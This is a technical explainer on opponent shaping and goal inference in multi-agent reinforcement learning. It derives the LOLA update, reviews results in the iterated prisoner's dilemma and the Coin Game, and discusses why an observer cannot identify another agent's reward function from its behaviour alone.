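# Inferring other agents' goals from how they learn: opponent shaping and goal recognition in multi-agent reinforcement learning

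## Background on learning agents, their updates and their goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several such agents learning in the same environment, like cars at a junction or players in a repeated game. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and their behaviour changes as they learn. An agent that could predict the others' behaviour and infer their goals could better cooperate with them, compete with them or influence them.

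In opponent shaping, an agent predicts how another agent's behaviour will change in its next round of learning, and chooses its own behaviour partly to influence that change. These methods usually assume that the other agent's reward is known. Goal recognition and inverse reinforcement learning methods try to infer another agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal may be a full reward function or one item from a list of possible targets. In both literatures, "opponent" means any other agent in the environment, friendly or hostile. An agent that is good at opponent shaping may still be far from able to infer goals.

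### Two agents in one environment

The standard formal setting is a stochastic game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the shaping method LOLA, describes it roughly as follows. At each step, the environment is in some state s, agent 1 picks an action u¹ and agent 2 picks an action u². The state and the two actions together determine the probability of each possible next state and, through each agent's own reward function, that agent's reward. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent's discounted return is its current reward, plus γ times the next one, plus γ × γ times the one after that, and so on.

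An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, described by parameters θ. In a simple repeated game, θ may be a few probabilities; in a harder one, it is the weights of a neural network. Agent 1's parameters are θ¹ and agent 2's are θ². The value function V¹(θ¹, θ²) is agent 1's expected discounted return when the agents play with those parameters, and V²(θ¹, θ²) is agent 2's. The superscripts 1 and 2 label the agents and are not powers; squares are written as products, such as θ² × θ².

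The simplest way to learn in such a game is to ignore the fact that the other agent is learning too. Foerster and colleagues call an agent that does this a naive learner. It computes the gradient of its own return, that is, the direction in which a small change to its own parameters raises that return fastest, while holding the other agent's parameters fixed. Then it moves a little way in that direction. With step sizes δ and η, two naive learners update like this:

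new θ¹ = θ¹ + δ · ∂V¹/∂θ¹

new θ² = θ² + η · ∂V²/∂θ²

The second term on each line is the agent's learning step. Each gradient depends on both agents' parameters, so each agent's policy affects the direction in which the other learns, even if neither agent takes this into account.

Treating the other agent as fixed is convenient, but it causes problems when that agent is also learning. Suppose that entering a junction earns agent 1 a reward of 1 if agent 2 gives way and −10 if it does not. While agent 2 gives way 95% of the time, entering is worth 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 on average. If agent 2 learns to give way only 85% of the time, entering is worth 0.85 − 1.50 = −0.65. The rules of the game are the same, but agent 1's environment has changed because it includes agent 2's policy. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Experience that agent 1 gathered a few updates ago reflects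 a policy that agent 2 no longer follows, and Foerster and colleagues note that training often becomes unstable or settles on poor outcomes as a result. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) classifies a large number of existing algorithms by how they cope with this problem. Standard deep reinforcement learning mostly did not cope with it. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), a post announcing LOLA, remarked that such an agent sees no inherent difference between another learner and part of the scenery, "say a tree".

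### Policy, learning step and goal

Treating agent 2 as an agent rather than as part of the environment can mean inferring its policy, its learning step or its goal, and each requires different evidence. The three are easiest to distinguish in the set-up Foerster and colleagues use for their experiments with sampled play, where agents keep their policies fixed within an episode (one complete run of the game) and learn only between episodes.

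Agent 1 infers agent 2's policy by watching its actions within an episode. If agent 2 takes an action on 30% of its visits to a state, 30% is a reasonable estimate of the probability its policy gives to that action there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that estimates made this way converge on the true policy as long as every state keeps recurring. An observer using a neural network applies the same idea by fitting parameters that make the observed actions as likely as possible. The estimate is out of date as soon as agent 2 updates its policy.

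Agent 2 updates its policy between episodes, so each learning step appears as the difference between one policy and the next. Even if agent 1 has seen past steps, it needs some account of how agent 2 learns to predict the next one. It can take agent 2's value function V² and learning rate η as given and calculate the gradient, but then it has assumed the goal rather than inferred it. It can also extrapolate from a pattern in earlier steps, which requires no assumption about the goal.

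An observer can infer agent 2's goal from its actions within an episode, from how it changes between episodes, or from both. The actions are informative if agent 2 is already good at what it is trying to do, and the changes are informative if it is improving in a way that the observer understands. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives two reasons for studying the changes. First, an agent in a multi-agent environment may have to decide whether to cooperate or compete long before its opponent has become an expert. Second, a learner makes instructive mistakes. A driver practising on a new circuit gets into dangerous situations and learns to avoid them, whereas an expert rarely enters them, so an observer who watches only the expert never finds out how bad they are.

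To infer an agent's goals, an observer needs an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. "The agent acts optimally" is one such model, and "the agent follows the gradient of its return" could serve as another. LOLA's opponent modelling estimated the other agent's policy parameters, and OpenAI's announcement of LOLA listed inferring rewards from observed learning as future work.

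### Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or a record of actions, and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called its main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is constant, so every action is optimal and the reward function is consistent with any behaviour.

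Some of the degenerate answers are plausible enough that a sensible observer would not throw them out. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, we can add Φ(current state) − γ × Φ(next state) to the agent's reward in each state, averaging over next states where chance is involved. If Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, this adds 5 to a household robot's reward for each step it spends in the kitchen and subtracts 5γ for each action that leads there. The subtraction comes one step before the addition, so discounting makes the two cancel exactly. Over a whole run, the discounted changes sum to Φ of the starting state, which the robot cannot influence. The robot therefore has no reason to behave differently, even though the new reward function, unlike the original, appears to describe a robot that likes kitchens.

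Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof that this addition to the reward leaves the policy unchanged for agents that choose better actions more often but not always the best one. (Formally, such an agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random.) The addition raises the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ of that state, and the agent's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between action values. The converse also holds for these agents, a result Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. With the environment and the discount factor fixed, two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by such a term. More data does not help, since even an observer who knew the policy perfectly could not tell which of these reward functions the agent has.

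An agent's policy does not contain enough information to determine its reward function. In an environment with ten states and four actions, the reward function consists of forty numbers. The policy gives four probabilities per state, but they must add up to one, so only three per state are independent, or thirty in all. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state. Cao and colleagues identify these with the value the agent places on being in each state, and so describe the basic difficulty as separating the reward an agent gets now from the reward it expects later.

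Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant. Economists who study sequences of choices have long assumed a known reward for one action in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, as Kang explains, that action is the replacement, and the modeller supplies its cost. Both methods are hard to apply during a game, because agent 1 cannot change its opponent's discount factor and rarely knows the true reward for any of its opponent's actions. Unlike a bystander, agent 1 can change the environment that agent 2 faces by changing its own policy. The theorem of Cao and colleagues does not directly cover this case, because agent 2's average reward for each action may change too.

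Games add further ambiguities. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, consider an observer who sees two players in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and wants to know their payoffs. Payoffs of zero for every outcome would fit any equilibrium, so Barbara and colleagues try to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit. Even this can fail, because no realistic amount of data can distinguish an action that a player never uses from one used once in a million rounds, and the sets of possible payoffs in the two cases are very different. If the player never uses the action, the observer can conclude only that it is no better than the action the player does use, but if the player uses it even rarely, the two must be exactly equally good. Estimation becomes feasible only if every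 action in use has some minimum probability, or if the observer settles for approximate equilibrium.

Finding payoffs that fit the observed behavior also achieves less in a game than it does with a single agent. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that different equilibria of the same game can have different values to the players. Drawing on that paper, Barbara and colleagues warn that an equilibrium computed from recovered payoffs may do arbitrarily badly in the original game unless further restrictions apply.

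All of this assumes that the behavioural model is right. Skalse and Abate doubt that it ever is for humans, whose discounting and risk attitudes differ from textbook models, and they ask how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Artificial learners should be easier, because somebody wrote the learning rule and an observer might know it exactly. We can therefore assume that the observer knows the rule and ask what remains to be inferred.

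### Predicting every step without knowing the goal

Let each agent's policy consist of a single number, and let agent 2 be a naive learner with step size η and the value function

V² = k · (θ¹ × θ² − ½ × θ² × θ²) + g(θ¹)

Here k is a positive constant and g can be any smooth function of agent 1's parameter alone. To find agent 2's learning step, differentiate with respect to θ² while holding θ¹ fixed. The first product contributes θ¹, the second contributes −θ², and g contributes nothing because θ² does not appear in it. The gradient is k(θ¹ − θ²), so

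agent 2's learning step = ηk(θ¹ − θ²)

At each update, agent 2 closes a fraction ηk of the gap between its parameter θ² and agent 1's parameter θ¹. Suppose agent 1 holds θ¹ at 1 and agent 2 starts from θ² = 0. If k = 1 and η = 0.1, the first step is 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. If k = 2 and η = 0.05, the first step is 0.05 × 2 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. In both cases θ² then moves to 0.19 and 0.271. The two cases would also match each other for any other choice of θ¹, because k and η enter the step only as a product. Agent 1 can therefore infer from the steps that ηk = 0.1, but not the separate values of η and k.

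The function g is even harder to infer because it does not appear in the formula. The following four versions of agent 2 learn identically.

| k | η | g(θ¹) | First step from θ² = 0 | V² once θ² has reached θ¹ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 × θ¹ | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −5 × θ¹ | 0.1 | −4.5 |

When both parameters are 0, all four agents have a return of 0. When agent 1 moves to θ¹ = 1 and agent 2 follows, the agent in the third row ends up much better off and the one in the fourth row much worse off. Agent 1 can predict every learning step of either one perfectly and still not know whether its own choice helps or harms agent 2. An agent can therefore predict another's learning perfectly without knowing the other's goal.

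Agent 1 has learned something about agent 2's goal, namely that agent 2 does best by matching agent 1. Together with ηk, that is enough to steer agent 2. Not knowing the scale of agent 2's rewards is also fairly harmless, since doubling all of an agent's rewards while halving its step size doesn't change its behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues, whose method fits learning rates and reward weights together when the rates are unknown, normalise the true and recovered weights before comparing them. If an agent has several concerns, an observer can still infer their relative importance. The scale matters when comparing agent 2's gains with agent 1's, for instance to maximise the total.

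The loss of g is more serious, and it is not a quirk of this formula. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show that any finite game splits into parts, one of which they call nonstrategic: for each player, it contains payoffs that depend on what the others do and not on the player's own choice. Changing this part leaves every equilibrium where it was. It can, however, decide whether those equilibria are good or bad for the players, and Candogan and colleagues show that a suitable change to it can make the equilibria of a game coincide with its efficient outcomes, those in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. (A related ambiguity affects no-regret learners, for whom payoff-equivalent matrices, which give the same best responses, look alike.)

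The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a stark example. In the version that Foerster and colleagues use, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting therefore raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. The loss of 2 is what makes the game a dilemma, and it lies entirely in the nonstrategic part of the payoffs. Without it, defection would hurt nobody, yet naive learners would take the same steps towards defection.

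Two changes to the set-up would each make some of this information appear in agent 2's updates. The first is to have the players meet repeatedly, with agent 1 answering defection with defection. Agent 2's own choices then affect how often it suffers the cost of 2, so that cost enters its gradient. The second is to make agent 2 a shaping agent instead of a naive one. Its update then takes into account how its parameters will change agent 1's next step and how that change will affect its own payoff, so the slope of g appears in the update whenever agent 1's step depends on θ². An observer who knew V¹ and both step sizes could in principle infer from that update whether agent 1's choices help or harm agent 2.

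## LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a rule for updating an agent's policy. A LOLA agent tries to raise the return it will get after the other agent's next learning step, accounting for how its own policy affects that step, whereas a naive learner treats the other agent as fixed. This requires a model of how the other agent learns, including what that agent is trying to maximise. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents this information and tested how they used it.

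### Deriving the update

Let agent 1 be the LOLA agent. A naive learner in its place would climb V¹(θ¹, θ²), its return under the current policies. Foerster and colleagues have it climb

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

instead, where Δθ² is the learning step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take. If the step is small, agent 1 can treat its return as changing in a straight line as θ² moves (a first-order Taylor expansion):

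V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² · ∂V¹/∂θ²

Agent 1 still needs a value for Δθ². Foerster and colleagues assume that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, so

Δθ² = η · ∂V²/∂θ²

Substituting this into the line above gives the quantity that agent 1 tries to increase:

V¹ + η · ∂V²/∂θ² · ∂V¹/∂θ²

The last step is to differentiate with respect to θ¹. Both factors in the product depend on θ¹, so the product rule yields two terms, and the full gradient has three parts:

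- the naive gradient, ∂V¹/∂θ¹
- a prediction term, η · ∂V²/∂θ² · ∂²V¹/∂θ¹∂θ²
- a shaping term, η · ∂V¹/∂θ² · ∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²

The prediction term adjusts agent 1's gradient to the place where agent 2 is about to be. The shaping term reflects agent 1's power to change where that place is. Foerster and colleagues drop the prediction term, on the grounds that LOLA is about shaping, and leave the effect of keeping it to future work. Their update is therefore

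new θ¹ = θ¹ + δ · ∂V¹/∂θ¹ + δη · ∂V¹/∂θ² · ∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²

The factor ∂V¹/∂θ² gives the direction in which changing θ² would benefit agent 1. The mixed second derivative of V² measures how much a small change in θ¹ changes agent 2's gradient. If both are positive, raising θ¹ shifts agent 2's step in the direction that benefits agent 1. When the policies have many parameters, the first factor becomes a vector and the second a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. Multiplying them sums the contributions from all of agent 2's parameters.

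Agent 2's goal affects the update only through that mixed derivative, so any part of V² that depends on θ¹ alone has no effect, as with g in the earlier example.

A small example makes the three parts concrete. Let the agents have one parameter each, with

V¹ = θ² + θ¹ × θ² − ½ × θ¹ × θ¹

V² = θ¹ + θ¹ × θ² − ½ × θ² × θ²

V² is V¹ with the agents swapped. Suppose θ¹ = 1, θ² = 0 and η = 0.1. Agent 1's naive gradient is θ² − θ¹ = −1. Agent 2's gradient is θ¹ − θ² = 1, so its next step is +0.1. The mixed derivative of V¹ is 1, so the prediction term is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Agent 1 gains from a higher θ² at the rate 1 + θ¹ = 2, and the mixed derivative of V² is also 1, so the shaping term is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. A naive agent 1 would change θ¹ by −δ. A LOLA agent, which adds the shaping term but not the prediction term, would change it by (−1 + 0.2)δ = −0.8δ. The LOLA agent gives up some return now because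 a high θ¹ leads agent 2 to increase θ².

### Predicting a step without shaping it

An agent can anticipate another's learning without trying to influence it. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed a method in which each player forecasts the other's next strategy and then follows its own gradient, evaluated at that forecast. In effect, the method keeps the naive gradient and the prediction term but omits the shaping term. In the example above, agent 1 would change θ¹ by −0.9δ, only because it expects θ² to be 0.1 instead of 0.

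Zhang and Lesser prove that in games with two players and two actions, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if the forecast does not reach too far ahead. This holds even if only one player forecasts and the other is a plain gradient learner. The forecasting player must know the other's current strategy and either its current gradient or its payoff matrix, so this prediction depends on information about the opponent's goal. They also offer a practical approximate algorithm in which an agent observes only its own rewards.

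Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call the forecasting method LookAhead. They point out that LOLA's objective treats agent 2's next step as a function of the θ¹ that agent 1 is about to choose, even though agent 2 cannot respond to the new θ¹ until the step after that if both agents update at the same time. This objection is fair for a single round of updates. It matters less over a long run of learning, because agent 1's change does affect agent 2's gradient, one update later than the formula assumes.

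LookAhead also has better mathematical guarantees, as Letcher and colleagues prove. But it gives an agent no reason to reward or punish, and rewarding and punishing matter a great deal in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### How shaping leads to tit-for-tat

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, LOLA has nothing to work with. Write p¹ and p² for the two agents' probabilities of cooperating. With the payoffs given earlier, agent 2's expected payoff is

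V² = −2 + 2p¹ − p²

There is no product of p¹ and p² here, so the mixed derivative is zero and the shaping term vanishes. Agent 2 gains 1 by defecting, no matter what agent 1 does.

In the iterated version, the same two agents play repeatedly, and each can base its choice on earlier rounds. Foerster and colleagues limit this memory to one round. A policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperation, D means defection, and agent 1's action comes first.

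Tit-for-tat, one such policy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Two tit-for-tat players each get −1 per round, while two players who always defect each get −2. Both pairs are Nash equilibria, and the repeated game has infinitely many others, so the agents can't choose among them on the basis of equilibrium alone.

To see how the shaping term favours reciprocity, suppose that agent 1's probability of cooperating is higher by d after agent 2 cooperates than after it defects, and that agent 2 ignores previous rounds. If agent 2 cooperates in some round instead of defecting, it loses 1 immediately and gains an average of 2d in the next round, which the discount factor of 0.96 reduces to 1.92d. Cooperating therefore increases agent 2's return if d is above about 0.52, as it is under tit-for-tat, where d is 1.

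A naive agent 1 has no reason to raise d, because it treats agent 2's policy as fixed, and against a fixed policy that ignores the past, each act of cooperation lowers its payoff by 1. The shaping term gives it a reason, since agent 1 benefits when agent 2 cooperates more, and a larger d shifts agent 2's gradient towards cooperation. The product of these two effects is positive, so the update raises d, making agent 1 more likely to cooperate after cooperation and less likely after defection. If both agents learn this way, each gives the other an incentive to cooperate.

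### Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

With so few parameters, Foerster and colleagues can calculate the value functions exactly. The two policies determine the probability of each outcome in the opening round, which they collect in a vector p₀, and the probability of moving from any outcome to any other, which they collect in a matrix P. Agent 1's rewards for CC, CD, DC and DD form the list r¹ = (−1, −3, 0, −2), and agent 2's form r² = (−1, 0, −3, −2). Adding up all future rounds gives

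V¹ = p₀ · (I − γP)⁻¹ · r¹

V² = p₀ · (I − γP)⁻¹ · r²

where I is the identity matrix. Agents that use these formulas get exact gradients and second derivatives. A second version of each agent estimates the same quantities from batches of 4,000 sampled episodes, by the policy-gradient method that is standard in reinforcement learning.

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind in the prisoner's dilemma and in repeated matching pennies. Returns in the table are normalised to an average per round.

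| Pair of agents | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma: return (standard deviation) | Matching pennies: equilibrium play | Matching pennies: standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0.06 |

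In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners end up almost always defecting against each other, while LOLA agents almost always cooperate. Sampling makes LOLA less reliable, but the same overall difference remains.

The returns show clearly which agents cooperated, but the tit-for-tat percentages are harder to interpret. If 20.8% of the naive pairs had settled into tit-for-tat and the rest had defected, their average return would be about −1.79, but it was −1.98. Foerster and colleagues describe the percentage as the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat, and it may include partial agreement with that policy.

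Letcher and colleagues ran the game again with 300 training runs for each of several methods. LOLA agents again mostly played tit-for-tat, while naive learners and LookAhead agents mostly defected. LookAhead agents use only the term that predicts the opponent's learning, and Letcher's LOLA agents also use the shaping term, so the comparison isolates the shaping term as the source of cooperation.

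Results with sampled play deserve more caution. *DiCE* (2018) introduced LOLA-DiCE, a variant that estimates the look-ahead objective directly from samples and likewise assumes an opponent that learns by policy gradients. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the official code for that experiment used one fixed random seed, and performance varied widely with other seeds. The original LOLA experiments, with 50 runs, are better evidence of how LOLA performs with sampled play.

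### Who gains by switching to LOLA

Two LOLA agents do well together, but whether an agent should use LOLA also depends on how LOLA does against naive or more sophisticated learners. Foerster and colleagues therefore paired different kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients. They included a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent instead of a naive learner.

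| Agent A | Agent B | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Naive | LOLA | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Naive | Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent that switches from naive learning to LOLA gains 0.71 per round if the other agent is naive and 0.50 if the other uses LOLA, so LOLA is the better choice in this game either way. A naive agent whose partner switches to LOLA also benefits, going from −1.99 to −1.54, though it gets less than its partner. Shaping here partly exploits the naive agent, but it also moves both agents away from an outcome that was bad for both.

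A second-order agent, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent, gains nothing from the extra level of reasoning. Against a LOLA agent it gets −1.17, whereas another LOLA agent would get −1.04. This is slightly surprising, because the second-order agent models its opponent correctly, while two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is naive. In the prisoner's dilemma this mistake does no visible harm, but Letcher and colleagues constructed a different game in which it leaves both agents worse off, and several later methods try to correct it.

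LOLA can also work when its opponents are not the naive gradient learners it assumes. In a round-robin tournament of 1,000 episodes with 200 steps each, exact LOLA agents played against several older algorithms, including Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action and favour the best. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished around the middle in matching pennies. Throughout the tournament, however, the LOLA agents knew their opponents' payoffs.

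### Matching pennies does not need shaping

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability, since the other player can exploit any lean towards heads or tails.

A simplified one-round version shows why naive learners fail. Let θ¹ and θ² measure how far each player leans towards heads. Up to a constant factor, the players' values are V¹ = θ¹θ² and V² = −θ¹θ². A naive agent 1 changes θ¹ by δθ², and a naive agent 2 changes θ² by −δθ¹, so they circle the equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues use this game to show that the circle widens with every step.

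For agent 1, ∂V¹/∂θ² is θ¹ and the mixed derivative of V² is −1, so the shaping term is −ηθ¹, which reduces any lean agent 1 has. The same happens to agent 2, and with equal small step sizes the two spiral inwards. Foerster and colleagues suggest a similar reading of their results, that exploiting the opponent's lean increases an agent's immediate reward but leaves it more exposed to the opponent's next learning step.

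The prediction term in this simplified game is also −ηθ¹, so a LookAhead agent, which does not try to influence its opponent, would move exactly as the LOLA agent does. This fits Zhang and Lesser's proof that prediction alone leads to equilibrium in two-action games. The strong results in matching pennies show that anticipating the other player's learning helps. The evidence for shaping comes from the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, a harder version of the same problem.

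### The Coin Game

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed the Coin Game, a social dilemma in which cooperating takes a series of moves. A red player and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid, where red and blue coins appear at random. A player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

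A player gains by taking any coin. But if both players take whichever coin is nearest, half of the coins they collect are the wrong colour, and together they gain an average of 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 points per coin, compared with 1 point per coin if each takes only its own colour.

Lerer and Peysakhovich solved the game by building reciprocity into the agent. They trained one policy to maximise the players' total points and another to maximise the agent's own. The agent tracks how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the gain. Two such agents averaged 63 points, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Calculating the partner's gain requires the partner's reward function, so this method also assumes the partner's goal is known.

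Foerster and colleagues wanted to see whether reciprocity would emerge from the learning rule without anyone coding it in. The Coin Game has no formula for the value functions, and each policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, so the agents had to use the sampled version of the update. Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while LOLA agents with access to each other's network parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time.

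At 80%, one coin in five takes 2 points from the other player, so the pair gains an average of 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 points per coin, compared with 0 for indiscriminate players and 1 for perfect cooperators.

The iterated prisoner's dilemma provides stronger evidence than the Coin Game that LOLA's shaping term produces cooperation. The Coin Game experiment relied on a few runs with sampled gradients. In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues could calculate the gradients exactly, and Letcher and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran the game.

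### What the opponent-modelling version infers

So far agent 1 has been able to read agent 2's policy parameters directly. Competitors do not normally hand these over, and Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version that estimates them. Agent 1 watches agent 2's actions u²ₜ in states sₜ and chooses the parameters that make those actions most likely:

estimated θ² = the θ² that maximises Σₜ log π²(u²ₜ | sₜ)

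Here π² is the probability that a policy with parameters θ² assigns to the action. Agent 1 refits the estimate to recent data as agent 2 changes, and uses it in the LOLA update in place of the true θ².

With this version, only about 60% of the coins that agents picked up in the Coin Game were their own colour. By the same arithmetic, the pair gains 0.2 points per coin, a third of what LOLA agents with full access achieve. Training was also less stable. OpenAI listed instability among the method's drawbacks, along with its heavy use of memory and computation.

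Foerster and colleagues blame errors in the estimated parameters, since networks with different parameters can behave identically. They note, for example, that shuffling the units within a layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Shuffling alone should be harmless, because the shuffled network also learns in the same way, but other differences affect learning. In many networks, one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing the network's actions, but a gradient step of a given size will then change the behaviour of the original and rescaled networks by different amounts. An observer can therefore predict agent 2's current behaviour perfectly and still estimate poorly how it will learn.

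Even if the fit were perfect, agent 1 would have recovered only a policy. The update also needs the mixed second derivative of V², and Foerster and colleagues estimate it from sampled episodes as

∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ² = the average over episodes of Σₜ γᵗ · r²ₜ · Aₜ · Bₜ

where γᵗ is the discount factor raised to the power t. Aₜ adds up, over agent 1's actions so far, how much a small change in θ¹ would have raised the log-probability of each. Bₜ does the same for agent 2's actions and θ². Both can be computed from the actions and the two policies. The remaining ingredient, r²ₜ, is the reward that agent 2 received at step t.

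Agent 1 cannot infer the opponent's reward, r²ₜ, from the fitted policy. In the experiments, each episode's record includes this reward along with the states, the actions and agent 1's own reward. With opponent modelling, LOLA therefore no longer needs access to the opponent's parameters, but it still needs the opponent's rewards. OpenAI's plan for future work, to infer "architectures and rewards from the observed learning", covers both remaining gaps, which are the kind of network whose learning agent 1 has to predict and the opponent's goal.

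The three versions of LOLA differ in how agent 1 gets the information it needs.

| Needed for the update | Exact LOLA | Sampled LOLA | LOLA with opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's parameters θ² | Given | Given | Estimated from its actions |
| Agent 2's goal | Given as a formula for V² | Given through its rewards | Given through its rewards |
| Agent 2's learning rule | Assumed: one naive gradient step | Assumed: one naive gradient step | Assumed: one naive gradient step |
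| Agent 2's step size η | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

Later restatements of LOLA make its assumptions about learning more explicit. *COLA* (2022) calls the step size in agent 1's calculation a look-ahead rate, to distinguish it from the rate at which agent 2 actually learns. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) likewise describes it as the rate agent 1 assumes for a naive opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich had already noted that LOLA needs explicit knowledge of the partner's learning rule.

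An error in the step size is usually the least serious of these. Because η multiplies the whole shaping term, an agent that overestimates its opponent's learning rate by a factor of two doubles the shaping term but leaves its direction correct. An error in the scale of agent 2's rewards has the same effect, but an error about the form of agent 2's goal can reverse the direction.

### Where symmetry comes in

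The derivation does not require the game to be symmetric. The update works the same way even if V¹ and V² have nothing in common, provided that agent 1 knows the relevant part of V².

In the test games, however, an agent that knows its own reward function and the type of game can work out its opponent's reward function. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2's rewards are agent 1's with the entries for CD and DC swapped. In the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich treat as symmetric, swapping the colours turns one agent's reward function into the other's. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so agent 2's reward is agent 1's with the sign reversed.

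Foerster and colleagues did not make their agents do this, as they supplied r² directly. But symmetry affects what one can conclude from the experiments. It makes the assumption of a known goal look cheaper than it is, because in these games an agent really could get the goal almost for free. A self-driving car that meets another car at a junction cannot assume that the other driver is in the same hurry, and it does not see a record of the other driver's rewards. (Even a small change of rules can break the symmetry of the Coin Game. If red won every tie for a coin, blue's prospects would no longer be red's with the colours exchanged.)

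### When the mirror image is wrong

Suppose that agent 1 does not know V² and fills the gap by assuming symmetry. Its own value function is the one from the earlier example,

V¹ = θ² + θ¹ × θ² − ½ × θ¹ × θ¹

and it therefore assumes that agent 2 has the mirror image,

assumed V² = θ¹ + θ¹ × θ² − ½ × θ² × θ²

In fact, one sign is different:

true V² = θ¹ − θ¹ × θ² − ½ × θ² × θ²

Agent 1 believes that agent 2 does best by matching θ¹, when agent 2 actually does best by setting θ² to −θ¹. At θ¹ = 1 and θ² = 0, with η = 0.1, the error has these effects:

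| | With the assumed V² | With the true V² |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's gradient | θ¹ − θ² = 1 | −θ¹ − θ² = −1 |
| Agent 2's learning step | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mixed second derivative of V² | 1 | −1 |
| Agent 1's shaping term, times δ | 2 × 1 × 0.1δ = +0.2δ | 2 × (−1) × 0.1δ = −0.2δ |
| Agent 1's whole update | −0.8δ | −1.2δ |

Agent 1 is right that it would benefit from a higher θ², but it tries to raise θ² by keeping θ¹ up, which lowers θ² instead.

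The damage lasts if agent 1 never revises its assumption. Suppose agent 2 learns naively from its true value function, and both agents keep taking small steps until their parameters stop changing. If agent 1 is also naive, both parameters settle at 0 and agent 1's return is 0. If agent 1 uses LOLA with the true V², it settles at θ¹ ≈ −0.048, which raises θ² to 0.048 and gives agent 1 a return of about 0.044. If it uses LOLA with the mirror image, it settles at θ¹ ≈ 0.053 and θ² ≈ −0.053, with a return of about −0.057, so shaping with the wrong goal leaves agent 1 worse off here than not shaping at all.

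However, agent 1 can easily detect the error if it can observe agent 2's parameters before and after the update. It predicts a step of +0.1 but sees a step of −0.1. Assuming agent 2 is a naive learner, this single observation rules out the mirror image. The LOLA update doesn't use this evidence, because it calculates the expected step afresh each time and never compares it with the step agent 2 took.

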